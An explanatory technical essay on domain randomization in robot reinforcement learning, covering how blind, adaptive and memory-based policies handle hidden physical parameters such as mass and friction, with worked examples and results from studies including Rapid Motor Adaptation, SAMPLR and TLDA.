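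A parameter can matter in this sense without being a needed variable. If one way of walking were best at every delay, the designer would have to include long delays in training so that the robot learned it, but the robot would gain nothing from measuring the delay. Conversely, a delivery robot may need the weight of each parcel as an input even if the simulator models every parcel perfectly. If a variable is of both kinds, and a designer follows the advice of Xie and colleagues but does not give the policy its value, the policy transfers to the real world but still behaves the same way for every value.

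### One finger movement for every object

Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, come closer to measuring the value of information, because they also trained an informed policy. Their robot hand, which has four fingers and 16 joints, holds an object in its fingertips and has to keep turning it about a vertical axis without a camera or touch sensors. In training, the objects were cylinders of random size, mass, friction and centre of mass.

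The informed policy received these properties from the simulator, along with the object's position. An adaptive policy estimated a compressed version of them from recent joint positions and commands. A third policy, the randomization-only baseline, trained for the same reward on varied objects but never received their properties. Qi and colleagues write that it "needs to learn a single gait", meaning one repeated pattern of finger movements, for all the objects.

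In simulation, on objects like those in training, the informed policy scored 234 for rotation and the baseline scored 176. Knowing the object's properties therefore added about 58 points, a quarter of the informed policy's score. The adaptive policy scored 222, recovering most of the difference. The 58-point gap only approximates the value of information, because the score measures only rotation, while the training reward also penalized effort and moving the object sideways. The gap may also be larger for a strictly blind policy. The controller's basic input covers three time steps, about 0.15 seconds, and if the baseline received the same input, it could have inferred something about the object.

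On the real hand, the baseline did much worse. The heavy objects in the table weighed over 100 grams and included a baseball, fruit and a cup. The irregular ones included a shuttlecock, a kiwi fruit and a container whose centre of mass moved. Each set had six objects, and each trial lasted up to 30 seconds.

| Result on the real hand | Randomization only | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy objects: average rotation | 9.67 radians | 23.96 radians |
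| Heavy objects: share of the trial before a fall | 72% | 98% |
| Irregular objects: average rotation | 6.59 radians | 19.22 radians |
| Irregular objects: share of the trial before a fall | 66% | 78% |

On heavy objects, the baseline managed about one and a half turns and the adaptive policy nearly four. Dropped objects account for part of that difference, but the baseline was also slower while holding the object. Dividing rotation by time held gives roughly 0.45 radians per second for the baseline and 0.8 for the adaptive policy. Qi and colleagues call the baseline "very slow and conservative" on these objects. Despite its caution, it dropped them sooner than the adaptive policy did.

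Among the irregular objects, the baseline was stable but slow with the container and the shuttlecock and largely failed with the other four. It did reasonably well on larger objects, which Qi and colleagues explain are easier to turn and made up a fair part of the training distribution. That fits the grip calculation, in which the policy's single action suits the cases that contribute most to the training average.

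The missing information explains only part of the real-world gap between the baseline and the adaptive policy. The baseline also had to handle unfamiliar shapes, because the hand had trained only on cylinders, and differences between simulated and real physics. The adaptive policy faced the same difficulties but could adjust as it went. The comparison in simulation better isolates the effect of the missing information, and it shows a much smaller gap.

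Qi and colleagues also found that the adaptive policy's average torque, or turning force at the joints, rose almost linearly with the mass of the object. They take this as evidence that the policy behaves differently with different weights. The result is suggestive, but a joint controller also tends to apply more torque when a heavier object pulls a finger away from its target, whether or not the policy has detected the weight.

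Varying the object's properties in training was still better than fixing them, even for a policy without access to those properties. Qi and colleagues trained a version of their adaptive method with a single size, mass and friction. It scored 172 on varied objects, about the same as the baseline, which had trained on varied objects without access to their properties. On objects beyond the training ranges, it scored only 88, while the baseline scored 141. The informed policy's results show how much more the baseline could have gained by knowing the properties.

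### A bicycle robot that did not slow down

A more recent study found no such slowdown. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues trained a two-wheeled robot to race down mountain-bike trails (*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, 2026). Its policy network has no memory, except that it receives its last action as an input. During training, the simulator varied the ground friction, the robot's mass by up to 10% and its centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres, and pushed the robot every few seconds.

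To test what randomization contributed, Jenelten and colleagues trained another policy without randomization or sensor noise, and ran both policies in simulation with the randomization off. The randomized policy was slightly faster on the standard trails, averaging about 2.7 metres per second compared with about 2.6 for the other, which is the opposite of what happened with the Laikago.

The comparison is rough because it uses a single random seed and a shortened training run, and it switches off many things at once. One of them was a random forward speed at the start of each episode, which Jenelten and colleagues say helped the robot discover a stable forward motion almost instantly. The extra speed may therefore come from easier learning and have little to do with friction or mass. The faster policy, trained with randomization, also crashed more often on the hardest trails, where 78% of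 its robots survived, compared with 88% without randomization.

The result is still compatible with the theory. Not knowing a variable's value hurts performance only if the best action changes appreciably over the variable's range, and changing the mass by up to 10% may hardly alter how a bicycle should steer. Xie and colleagues varied mass over twice that range and also varied delay, which directly limits how sharply a robot can correct its balance. But neither experiment measured how the best action changes with each variable, so this explanation remains a guess.

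On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Only the randomized policies could drive it, so a small difference in simulated speed did not matter. The Laikago had worked without randomization, but Xie and colleagues warned that other robots might give different results.

Friction was a harder problem. Jenelten and colleagues chose cautious friction ranges, yet they attributed 20 of the failures in 67 outdoor runs to wheel slip on dry gravel. The robot's map records the terrain's height and whether a point belongs to the trail, but not whether the surface is loose. A human rider who sees gravel can brake before the bend, but this policy has to use the same approach speed for gravel and packed earth when they look the same on its map. Wheel slip remained a common failure despite the careful choice of range, though the runs don't show how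 many of these failures a friction estimate would have prevented.

Jenelten and colleagues also used randomization to adjust the robot's boldness. On an indoor course with a ramp and a gap, they spent months tuning the track and the randomization ranges so that the policy was careful enough to avoid damaging crashes but aggressive enough to clear the gap. This is a legitimate use of a blind policy's tendency towards the average, provided the designer knows that the ranges set how much risk the policy takes as well as represent real conditions.

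They list "Generalization costs speed" among the lessons of the project. A policy trained on a digital copy of one trail averaged 5.57 metres per second in simulation, while the policy trained on many trails averaged 3.26 on the real one. These figures are weaker evidence about blindness than they may appear, because they compare simulation with reality as well as one trail with many, and because the robot can partly see the shape of the trail ahead. The specialized policy seems to have memorized where the difficult turns are, which no policy could do on an unfamiliar trail.

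### When the training frequencies change the policy

In the grip example, changing the share of heavy objects changed the policy completely. It would not have changed an informed policy at all. Both facts follow from the condition of Jiang and colleagues that the previous section introduced: frequencies matter only where the history leaves the variable uncertain. Their derivation also covers the cases in between. For a policy $\pi$ that has seen the history $h$, the return it can expect from then on satisfies

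$$V(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; \sum_{\mu} \rho(\mu)\, P(h \mid \mu)\, V(\pi \mid h, \mu)$$

The factor $P(h \mid \mu)$ is the probability of that history if the variable has the value $\mu$, given the actions taken. The constant of proportionality is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

If the history fits only one value of $\mu$, every other term in the sum is zero. The frequency $\rho(\mu)$ then multiplies the returns of all policies equally, so changing it does not change the best policy. This holds only while the frequency stays above zero, because a policy gets no practice on a value that never appears in training. If the history is equally likely under every value, as it is for a robot that can sense nothing about the weight, the frequencies alone determine how much each value counts in the sum.

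When a policy has partial evidence of the variable's value, a skewed range can make it ignore that evidence. Suppose each object in the grip example carries a label that gives the right weight class 80% of the time. If half the objects are heavy, the robot does best to follow the label, and it averages 8. If nine in ten are heavy, then of every 100 objects, 18 are heavy with the wrong label and 8 are light with the right label. An object labelled light is therefore heavy 69% of the time, and the firm grip, which averages 6.9 on such objects, beats the medium grip. The policy learns to grip firmly regardless of the label. If it later works where half the objects are heavy, it averages 5, although following the label would average 8.

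Jiang and colleagues tested the condition in a small video game. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and in the last room it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level reveals which. The reward is 3 for eating the apple when it is correct, 10 for eating the banana when it is correct, and 0 for eating the wrong fruit. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always choosing it averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, while always choosing the banana averages 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. Without knowing the answer, the agent does best by always choosing the banana, even though it is usually wrong. An agent that knew the answer would average 2.1 + 3.0 = 5.1, which is 2.1 more. The apple becomes the better choice only when it is correct in more than 10/13, or about 77%, of levels.

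That threshold is close enough to 70% for a training program to cross it by accident. Jiang and colleagues used a curriculum, a procedure that replays more often the levels where it estimates the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. When the curriculum also controlled which fruit was correct, the apple's share rose and fell, the better choice kept switching with it, and the agent did worst. When the curriculum could choose only the rooms, and the apple stayed correct in 70% of levels, the agent solved harder layouts and learned to choose the banana.

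Ordinary randomization also kept the apple at 70%, but it averaged only about 1.0, probably because the agent struggled to learn its way through the rooms. That is a training failure unrelated to the hidden fruit. Using the right frequencies makes the best policy the correct one, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn that policy.

### Too little ice

The second experiment put a simulated racing car on tracks with patches of black ice, which the car's camera cannot show. The patches have no friction, so the car cannot brake or accelerate on them. Jiang and colleagues treat ice covering about 6% of a track on average as natural. After training, they tested the cars on longer and more complicated tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, both at the natural rate and with much more ice. A higher return means the car covered more of the track, faster.

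| Ice on the test track | Ordinary randomization | Curriculum that also controls the ice | Curriculum with ice at the natural rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The curriculum that controlled the ice has the lowest average in every row, though at 20% ice the difference from ordinary randomization is well within the uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues had warned that too much ice in training could make the driver over-cautious, but in their experiment the curriculum gave the car less ice than ordinary randomization did. Ice-free tracks are easier to drive and offer higher returns, so the car had more return to lose on them, and the curriculum chose them more often. A designer therefore can't assume that an automatic curriculum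 will always oversample the hard cases.

Keeping ice at its natural rate fixed the result on ordinary tracks but gave the car little practice on ice. SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues' method, separates how often the car trains on ice from how much ice it should expect. At each step, it works as follows.

1. The curriculum supplies a track, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. The car chooses an action from what it has observed on that track.
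3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first and redraws the ice. It uses the probabilities that would follow from the car's history if ice occurred at its natural rate.
4. The second simulator carries out the action, and the policy learns from the reward and the next state that result.

The car therefore encounters the difficult situations that ice creates, but it learns to act in them as though ice were as common as it really is. At the natural rate of ice, SAMPLR scored 616 and the curriculum that did not change the amount of ice scored 618, so the extra ice had not made the car overly cautious. On tracks with 40% ice, the scores were 195 and 75. Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's advantage over the other methods was statistically significant at 40% ice and above.

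The method still requires the frequency of ice in use and a simulator that can be reset to any given state. Jiang and colleagues supplied both, and their second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. Most simulators can be reset in this way. The frequency is harder to obtain for a new robot, because its designer may have no record of the floors it will cross or the loads it will carry. A blind policy then depends on the designer's guess about those frequencies, and the only way to reduce that dependence is to let the policy observe something that depends on the variable.

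## Policies that infer the variable from experience

A robot without a scale can estimate an object's weight by starting to lift it. If its fingers rise more slowly than it commanded, the object is probably heavy. To use this evidence, the policy needs some memory of its commands and their results. Training across a range of randomized weights leads a policy that can't detect weight to treat all objects alike, but a policy with memory can learn to infer the weight and adjust its grip, because doing so earns a higher average return.

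Bayes' rule describes how far the evidence should shift the robot's expectations:

$$P(\mu \mid h) \;=\; \frac{\rho(\mu)\, P(h \mid \mu)}{\sum_{\mu'} \rho(\mu')\, P(h \mid \mu')}$$

As before, $\rho(\mu)$ is the training frequency of $\mu$, and $P(h \mid \mu)$ is the probability of the history under that value. Before the robot touches anything, the left-hand side is $\rho(\mu)$. A slow lift is more likely with a heavy object, so observing one raises the probability that the object is heavy. Nobody has to program this rule into the policy. If better estimates lead to better grips, training the network to increase its average return is enough to favour one whose memory tracks the object's weight.

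### A test lift

Suppose the robot in the grip example can first lift the object slightly to feel whether it is light or heavy, and loses 1 point for doing so. It then chooses the right grip and earns 10, for an average of 9. The best blind policy averages 6 and the informed policy 10, so the test lift recovers three of the four points lost by not knowing the weight.

Testing is worthwhile only if knowing the weight raises the average score by more than the test lowers it. Suppose that 95% of the training objects are heavy. A policy that always grips firmly averages 9.5, so knowing the weight could add at most 0.5, while a policy that tests every object averages 9 whatever the mix. The best policy therefore doesn't test, even if it has plenty of memory, and it breaks every light object. If it later works where half the objects are heavy, it averages 5, while a policy that tested would average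 9. Testing improves the training score only when heavy objects make up between 10% and 90% of training. A designer whose recurrent network fails to adapt may blame the network when the cause is the mix of objects it was trained on.

A less reliable test can still be useful. If the lift gives the right answer 80% of the time and half the objects are heavy, the robot earns 8 on average by following the answer. Subtracting 1 for the lift leaves 7.

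If the robot knew the object's weight, the test lift would be the wrong action. It would earn 10 instead of 9 by immediately gripping a light object gently or a heavy one firmly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that when an agent is unsure which environment it is in, the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. A designer who works out the ideal behaviour for each weight separately will therefore never find the test lift.

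Ghosh and colleagues also use a guessing game to show that the best policy generally needs memory. An agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. If two labels are equally likely, an agent that remembers its last guess switches after a mistake and averages half a wrong guess per episode. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random every time, and averages one wrong guess. If it always gave the same answer, it would never finish half of its episodes. Memory is unnecessary when the variable is a true nuisance variable, but they prove that a policy that is best in most of the environments, but not all, can still do badly on average.

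### How the loss grows with the length of an episode

Memory is more valuable the more often the robot can reuse what it has learned. Suppose an episode contains $n$ objects, all of the same weight. Compared with the informed policy, a blind policy with the medium grip loses 4 points on each object, or $4n$ in total. A policy that tests the first object and remembers its weight loses only 1 point in total, whatever the value of $n$.

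Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). They assume that one of $M$ simulators matches the real machine exactly, and that training draws all $M$ equally often and finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use their full history. They define the gap as the best possible return on the real machine minus the trained policy's return there. The gap can be at most $H$ over an episode of $H$ steps.

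If every pair of simulators differs by some minimum amount in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$. If some of the simulators may be almost identical, the bound is

$$\text{Gap} \;=\; O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where $D$ limits how many steps the robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. Either way, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Without memory, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to $H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ in the worst case, so even a perfect learner pays something for finding out where it is.

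The core of the proof is short.

1. Construct a policy that tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that do not fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. (If some simulators are too alike to tell apart, a different exploring policy takes its place.) Let $C$ be its largest gap in any simulator.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$.
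3. No gap is negative, so the trained policy's gap in any single simulator is at most $M$ times the average, or $MC$.

The third step of the proof allows for a policy that does worse in one simulator to do better in the others. The same argument works for unequal frequencies if $1/\rho(\mu)$ replaces $M$. In the grip example, always testing loses 1 point on either weight. Light objects make up 5% of training, so the bound for them is $1/0.05 = 20$ points, and the trained policy loses 10 on each.

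The assumption about $D$ rules out mistakes that the robot cannot undo. Chen and colleagues show that without it the gap can again grow in proportion to $H$, even for a policy with memory. They also extend the result to continuous ranges, provided that similar simulators give the policy similar returns. The bound then gets worse as the range puts less probability near the real machine, so an overly wide range still weakens the guarantee for a policy with memory. The theorems explain why memory helps, but they can't predict how much it will help a particular robot, because the bounds include factors such as $M^3$ and there may be dozens of randomized parameters.

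### Memory on a real arm

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on their puck-pushing task. Their main network was recurrent, meaning it carried a set of internal numbers from one step to the next and updated them using the current state and the last action. The target position bypassed this memory because it contains no information about the physics. Another network had no recurrent memory but received the last eight states and actions, about a third of a second of history, as extra input.

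| Network | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained on one fixed simulator | 51% | 0% (10 trials) |
| No memory, randomized | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
| Last eight steps, randomized | 87% | 70% (20 trials) |
| Recurrent, randomized | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |

The ordering fits the theory, but in simulation recurrent memory adds only 8 points over no memory. On the real arm it adds 22, though the success rate without memory comes from 12 trials and has a standard error of 14 points. The gap in simulation is likely small partly because a policy without memory still sees the puck's position and speed, so it can push again if the puck stops short. Such corrections make up for not knowing the mass when a task allows several attempts, but not when the first error is irreversible, such as crushing a light object.

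Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which lowered its friction. The recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time, about the same as without the packet. They report this test only for the recurrent policy, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness came from memory.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A recurrent network has to learn on its own what to remember. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) split this problem into two easier ones in *RMA*. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, first trains a policy that is given information the real robot lacks, then trains a separate network to supply that information. They used it on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg.

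1. The simulator draws the mass and position of a payload, the strength of each of the 12 motors and the ground friction, and reads off the height of the terrain under the feet. Together these make 17 numbers.
2. A network called the encoder compresses the 17 numbers into eight.
3. The base policy receives those eight numbers, the robot's current sensor readings and its last action, and sets a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so the encoding comes to hold whatever helps the robot walk.
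4. A third network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator supplies the correct encoding $z$, and training minimizes the squared error $\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2$ of the estimate $\hat{z}$.
5. While collecting data for step 4, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are useless at first. The data therefore include the stumbles that follow from bad estimates, and the module learns to recover from them.
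6. On the real robot, the adaptation module takes the encoder's place. It updates its estimate ten times a second, and the base policy acts a hundred times a second on the latest one.

The method works because a joint rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the motors and the ground. The policy can therefore get information about these conditions from ordinary walking, without a separate test movement.

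Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, under somewhat harsher conditions than in training. Payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6, and friction ranged from 0.04 to 6.0 instead of 0.05 to 4.5. The simulator also redrew the parameters within an episode with a probability of 0.01 at each step, or about once a second, compared with 0.004 in training. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes per run.

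| Policy | Success rate | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization only | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit estimation of the parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Informed policy | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

The informed policy beat randomization alone by 13.8 points, and adaptation recovered 11.1 of them, or about 80%. Qi and colleagues modified this method for rotating objects with a robot hand, and the recovery was similar.

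Explicit estimation means predicting the 17 physical numbers instead of the encoding. A policy using this method succeeded less often than one that estimated nothing, although it walked slightly further on average. Kumar and colleagues conclude that exact estimation is difficult and unnecessary. If two parameters have the same effect on the robot, no network can infer from the robot's motion which one changed, and a policy that needs only their joint effect does not require that information.

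When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module, the success rate dropped to 52.1%, below the rate for randomization alone. The base policy had learned to depend on an accurate encoding and had not learned to act cautiously without one. On the real robot, the full system carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, while the version without the module mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. They did not test the randomization-only policy on the real robot because it might have damaged the hardware. The real-world results therefore show that the module helps a policy trained to use it, while the evidence against plain randomization comes from simulation.

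They also tried feeding the history directly into a single policy, which produced unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation. A learning algorithm may fail to find a policy that adapts, even when memory makes adaptation possible.

### When the estimate is poor

In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a harder case, a life-sized two-legged robot called Cassie, with 147 environment parameters instead of 17. They gave the module about two seconds of history, but its error stayed too high. They attribute this to the encoding not being fully observable from the robot's own movements. As a result, the base policy, which had been trained on perfect encodings, performed much worse.

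They added a third phase in which they froze the module and trained the base policy further on the module's imperfect estimates. In the grip example, a policy trained with the true weight always acts on the weight it receives. If half the objects are heavy and the estimate is right only 55% of the time, that policy averages 5.5. With further training on those estimates, it would learn to ignore them and use the medium grip, which averages 6.

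On Cassie, the improvement was modest. In a second, more detailed simulator, the error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.085 with the extra phase, 0.091 with the original method and 0.087 with a policy trained only to be robust. For sideways speed, the errors were 0.095, 0.097 and 0.115, in the same order. Both adaptive versions stayed stable at a friction coefficient of 0.2, while the robust policy needed 0.3, the lowest value in its training range.

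Training an informed policy first has another drawback. That policy receives the weight as an input, so it gains nothing from a test lift, and an adaptation module that learns only from its movements before the grip gets no evidence of the weight. Walking avoids the problem because every step loads the legs. If a task requires extra actions to gather information, the policy needs further reinforcement learning without access to the true values, so that those actions can increase its reward. Even then, a frozen module that never trained on test lifts may estimate the weight incorrectly from them.

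### What the Rubik's cube hand remembered

A recurrent policy can store physical information even if it is never trained to estimate it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained such a policy to turn the faces of a cube with a five-fingered hand. Their program automatically widened the randomization ranges as training progressed. The policy never received the cube's size or mass.

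In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Among the trials that reached the end, flips settled at about four seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first one. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, it slowed down and then recovered. This slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start, because by then the cube was in a convenient position. Part of the 1.6-second difference therefore reflects awkward starting positions rather than unknown physics.

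In another test, they kept the memory but redrew the physics, which caused more failures than erasing the memory did. They suggest that the policy kept acting on its outdated estimate of the physics.

To see what the policy's memory held, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from it whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the first step, the predictions were close to chance, which is about 50%. Within ten seconds, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed at 50–60% for its mass. A policy that turned a plain block stored more about mass. They think this is because that policy tosses the block, which requires judging force, whereas the cube policy flips the cube slowly and deliberately.

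This fits the idea that training favours remembering a variable in proportion to how useful it is. But slow, careful flips may reveal less about mass than tosses do, so the low accuracy could also be due to weak evidence.

### Randomizing mass so that a policy can infer it

Some designers now state explicitly that they randomize mass so that the policy will estimate it. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues followed Rapid Motor Adaptation to train a four-fingered hand to rotate objects without touch sensors or a camera. The informed policy, which they called the teacher, received an encoding of the object's position, size, mass, friction and centre of mass. The adaptive policy, which they called the student, estimated that encoding from the past 1.5 seconds of joint positions and commands (30 readings).

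At each reset, the simulator drew a mass between 0.01 and 0.25 kg and a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 3.0. Chen, Lu and colleagues say they used these ranges both for the familiar aim of keeping the teacher from depending on a single simulator and "to give the student a nontrivial inference target". If every object had the same mass, the module could always be right by outputting a constant for that part of the encoding, and it would not learn to infer mass.

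The student learns to tell masses apart from training examples that span a 25-fold range of mass, a range that would push a blind policy towards a compromise. The paper's experiments compare reward functions and fingertip shapes, so they don't measure how much the student's mass estimate improves its performance.

### Where inference fails

Different combinations of parameter values can produce the same evidence. To push a crate at a steady speed across a level floor, a robot has to overcome a friction force of $c\,m\,g$, where $c$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the mass and $g$ the strength of gravity. A 10 kg crate on a floor with a coefficient of 0.6 resists with the same force as a 20 kg crate on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3. From steady pushing, the robot can learn how hard to push but not whether the crate is light enough to lift. A sudden shove would reveal the difference, because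 the heavier crate gains speed more slowly. As with the test lift, the policy will learn to shove only if the later decision makes it worthwhile.

Other tests have too large a penalty. With equal shares of light and heavy objects, no test with a penalty above 4 is worth running. A test may make a walking robot fall. Kumar, Fu and colleagues point out that an earlier adaptation method needed four to eight minutes of walking in each new setting, and that on rocky ground a robot without a good policy would fall often and seriously damage itself in that time.

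The simulator also has to penalize test lifts by the right amount. If the penalty for a test lift is 1 point in training but the lift does 5 points' worth of damage in reality, a policy that averaged 9 in simulation will average 5 on the real machine, one point less than the blind policy with its medium grip.

A variable can also change before the policy has estimated it. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses half a second of history, or 50 steps. In a test with a 0.01 chance of new parameters at each step, about 61% of these windows ($0.99^{50}$) contain no change, compared with 82% at the training rate. The other 39% mix evidence from different conditions. Adaptation still came close to the informed policy in that test, but a slower method that searched for the best encoding over 40,000 samples succeeded in only 41.7% of episodes. In the extreme case, sensor noise changes at every step, and the last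 error doesn't help predict the next one, so the policy can only average over several readings.

A policy's memory can also fade. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for several seconds. They suggest, without having measured it, that the memory had lost the information needed for a flip because the cube had barely moved.

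The robot also has to make some decisions before it has any evidence. The real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably before its memory had captured how the cube behaves. When the A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet, its estimate changed only after its feet had begun to slip. It recovered in 90% of runs, but a faster robot might not have time to. More memory would not have helped Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle robot brake before a bend covered in loose gravel, because its history held no information about the gravel until its wheels reached it. Kumar, Fu and colleagues conclude that a truly reliable walking robot needs vision as well as a sense of its own movement. A camera can pick out gravel from a distance, but the policy learns to slow down for it only if gravel in the simulator both looks different and is slipperier.

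## Visual cues that randomization makes worthless

If a designer randomizes the colour of simulated ground independently of its friction, colour doesn't predict grip in training, and the policy learns to ignore it. A policy with memory can often infer a hidden mass, but it can't learn what colour indicates about grip if the simulator has removed the connection between them.

### Hidden and destroyed information

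Suppose that in a real warehouse every heavy object has a red label, every light object has a blue label, and half the objects are heavy. The simulator instead colours each label red or blue with equal probability, whatever the object's weight. If $w$ is the weight and $c$ is the colour, $P(c \mid w)$ is one half for both weights, so it cancels from Bayes' rule and leaves the prior, $P(w \mid c) = \rho(w)$. In the simulator, an object with a red label is therefore as likely to be light as heavy.

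A policy that gripped red-labelled objects firmly and blue-labelled ones gently would earn 10 in the warehouse. In the simulator, where label colour is randomized, the same policy would choose the wrong grip half the time and average 5, so training favours the medium grip, which earns 6. The resulting blind policy also earns 6 in the warehouse, even though its input includes every label.

A policy with memory could still find the weight with a test lift, but it would earn 9, one point less than if it could read the weight from the label.

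The designer also finds it harder to notice the loss. When a simulator hides the weight, giving the policy the true weight raises its simulated score from 6 to 10. Giving it a perfect reading of the colour adds nothing, because colour is unrelated to weight in that simulator. A causal diagram copied from the simulator's code also lacks the link between weight and colour, so the designer has to diagram the real warehouse to find such a cue.

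### When a cue is worth keeping

Randomizing the labels would be right if the warehouse used colours arbitrarily. A policy that had learned to follow them would average 5 there, one point less than the medium grip. Let $p$ be the probability that the real labels match the weights perfectly, with arbitrary labels as the only alternative. Following the labels then averages

$$10p + 5(1-p) \;=\; 5 + 5p$$

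which exceeds 6 when $p$ is above 0.2. With these rewards, the designer should discard the labels only if they are at least 80% sure that the colours mean nothing. If the medium grip earned 9 instead of 6, the threshold for keeping them would rise to 0.8.

The same arithmetic applies to a simulator that randomizes labels in only some episodes. As long as more than a fifth of the episodes keep the real colours, following the label earns the best average in training, and the policy earns the full 10 in the warehouse. Below a fifth, the policy reverts to the medium grip. Near that threshold, a small increase in randomization can make the policy stop using the label entirely.

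### Recolouring a finished image

Designers can also vary colour through data augmentation, training a network on altered copies of its images. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from domain randomization because augmentation changes the picture after the simulator has drawn it, without access to the simulator's parameters. This difference matters when a task refers to colour.

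Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, define a transformation $\phi$ as optimality-invariant if, for every observation $o$ and action $a$,

$$Q(o, a) = Q(\phi(o), a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid o) = \pi(\cdot \mid \phi(o))$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return after an action, and $\pi(\cdot \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action. Altering the image must leave both unchanged. Ma and colleagues give an example that meets this condition, trimming the edges of an image in which the robot always stands at the centre. Mirroring an image usually fails the condition, because a block on the left moves to the right and the old action reaches in the wrong direction.

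Randomly recolouring images can make colour useless as a cue in a task such as "pick up the red block". Suppose a red block and a blue block sit side by side, with red equally often on the left and on the right, and the robot earns 1 for picking up the red one. When red is on the left, reaching left is worth 1 and reaching right is worth 0. Swapping the colours in the image should swap these values, but the randomization program keeps the old ones. If it swaps the colours in half of all images, half the images with red on the left have the wrong values. A network that minimizes squared error then learns a value of 0.5 for both blocks, so the robot can only choose between them at random.

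A simulator can vary the blocks' colours without this conflict if it recolours them before the episode starts and then rewards the robot for picking up whichever one is red. The robot sees red blocks of many shapes in many places and learns to look for red. Randomizing the block colours can therefore improve the training or ruin the task, depending on whether the code updates which block earns the reward.

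Augmentation is often less destructive than in this example, because many methods also train on the unaltered images. If half the images stay unaltered, the learned values become 0.75 for the red block and 0.25 for the blue one, which are wrong but still lead the robot to pick up the right block. If every hue in an image shifts by the same amount, objects of the same colour still match, so a robot could still learn to put each block in a box of its own colour.

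### Protecting the pixels that matter

Yuan and colleagues propose Task-Aware Lipschitz Data Augmentation (TLDA), a way to alter images strongly without changing the parts the task depends on. The method is named after the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input.

1. The program takes an image $o$ and makes a blurred copy.
2. For a pixel at row $i$ and column $j$, it blends the blurred copy into the original around that point only. Call the result $\Phi(o,i,j)$.
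3. It runs the current policy on both images and computes a sensitivity score:

$$K_{ij} \;=\; \frac{D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \Phi(o,i,j)),\ \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)}{d\big(\Phi(o,i,j),\ o\big)}$$

4. It sets a mask $M$ to 1 wherever the score is at or above the image's average, and to 0 elsewhere.
5. It applies a strong augmentation to the whole image, giving $o'$, and then puts the original pixels back wherever the mask is 1:

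$$\tilde{o} \;=\; M \odot o + (1 - M) \odot o'$$

6. The critic trains on both the original image and $\tilde{o}$, with the same target value for each.

In step 3, $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, and $d$ is the distance between the two images. In practice, Yuan and colleagues measured the change in the policy's output with Euclidean distance because it produced sharper maps. They also treated the denominator as constant and scored only every fifth pixel. The program recalculates the scores at every training step.

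They also prove an upper limit on how far an augmentation can change the value of an action:

$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(\phi(s),a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,r_{\max}\,\big(K_{\pi}\,\lVert d(\phi)\rVert_{\infty} + 1\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $K_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant and $\lVert d(\phi)\rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest change the augmentation makes to a state. Even when $K_\pi$ is zero, the right-hand side equals $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is already the most that two action values can differ. The bound therefore gives the method little support, and the case for it has to rest on experiments.

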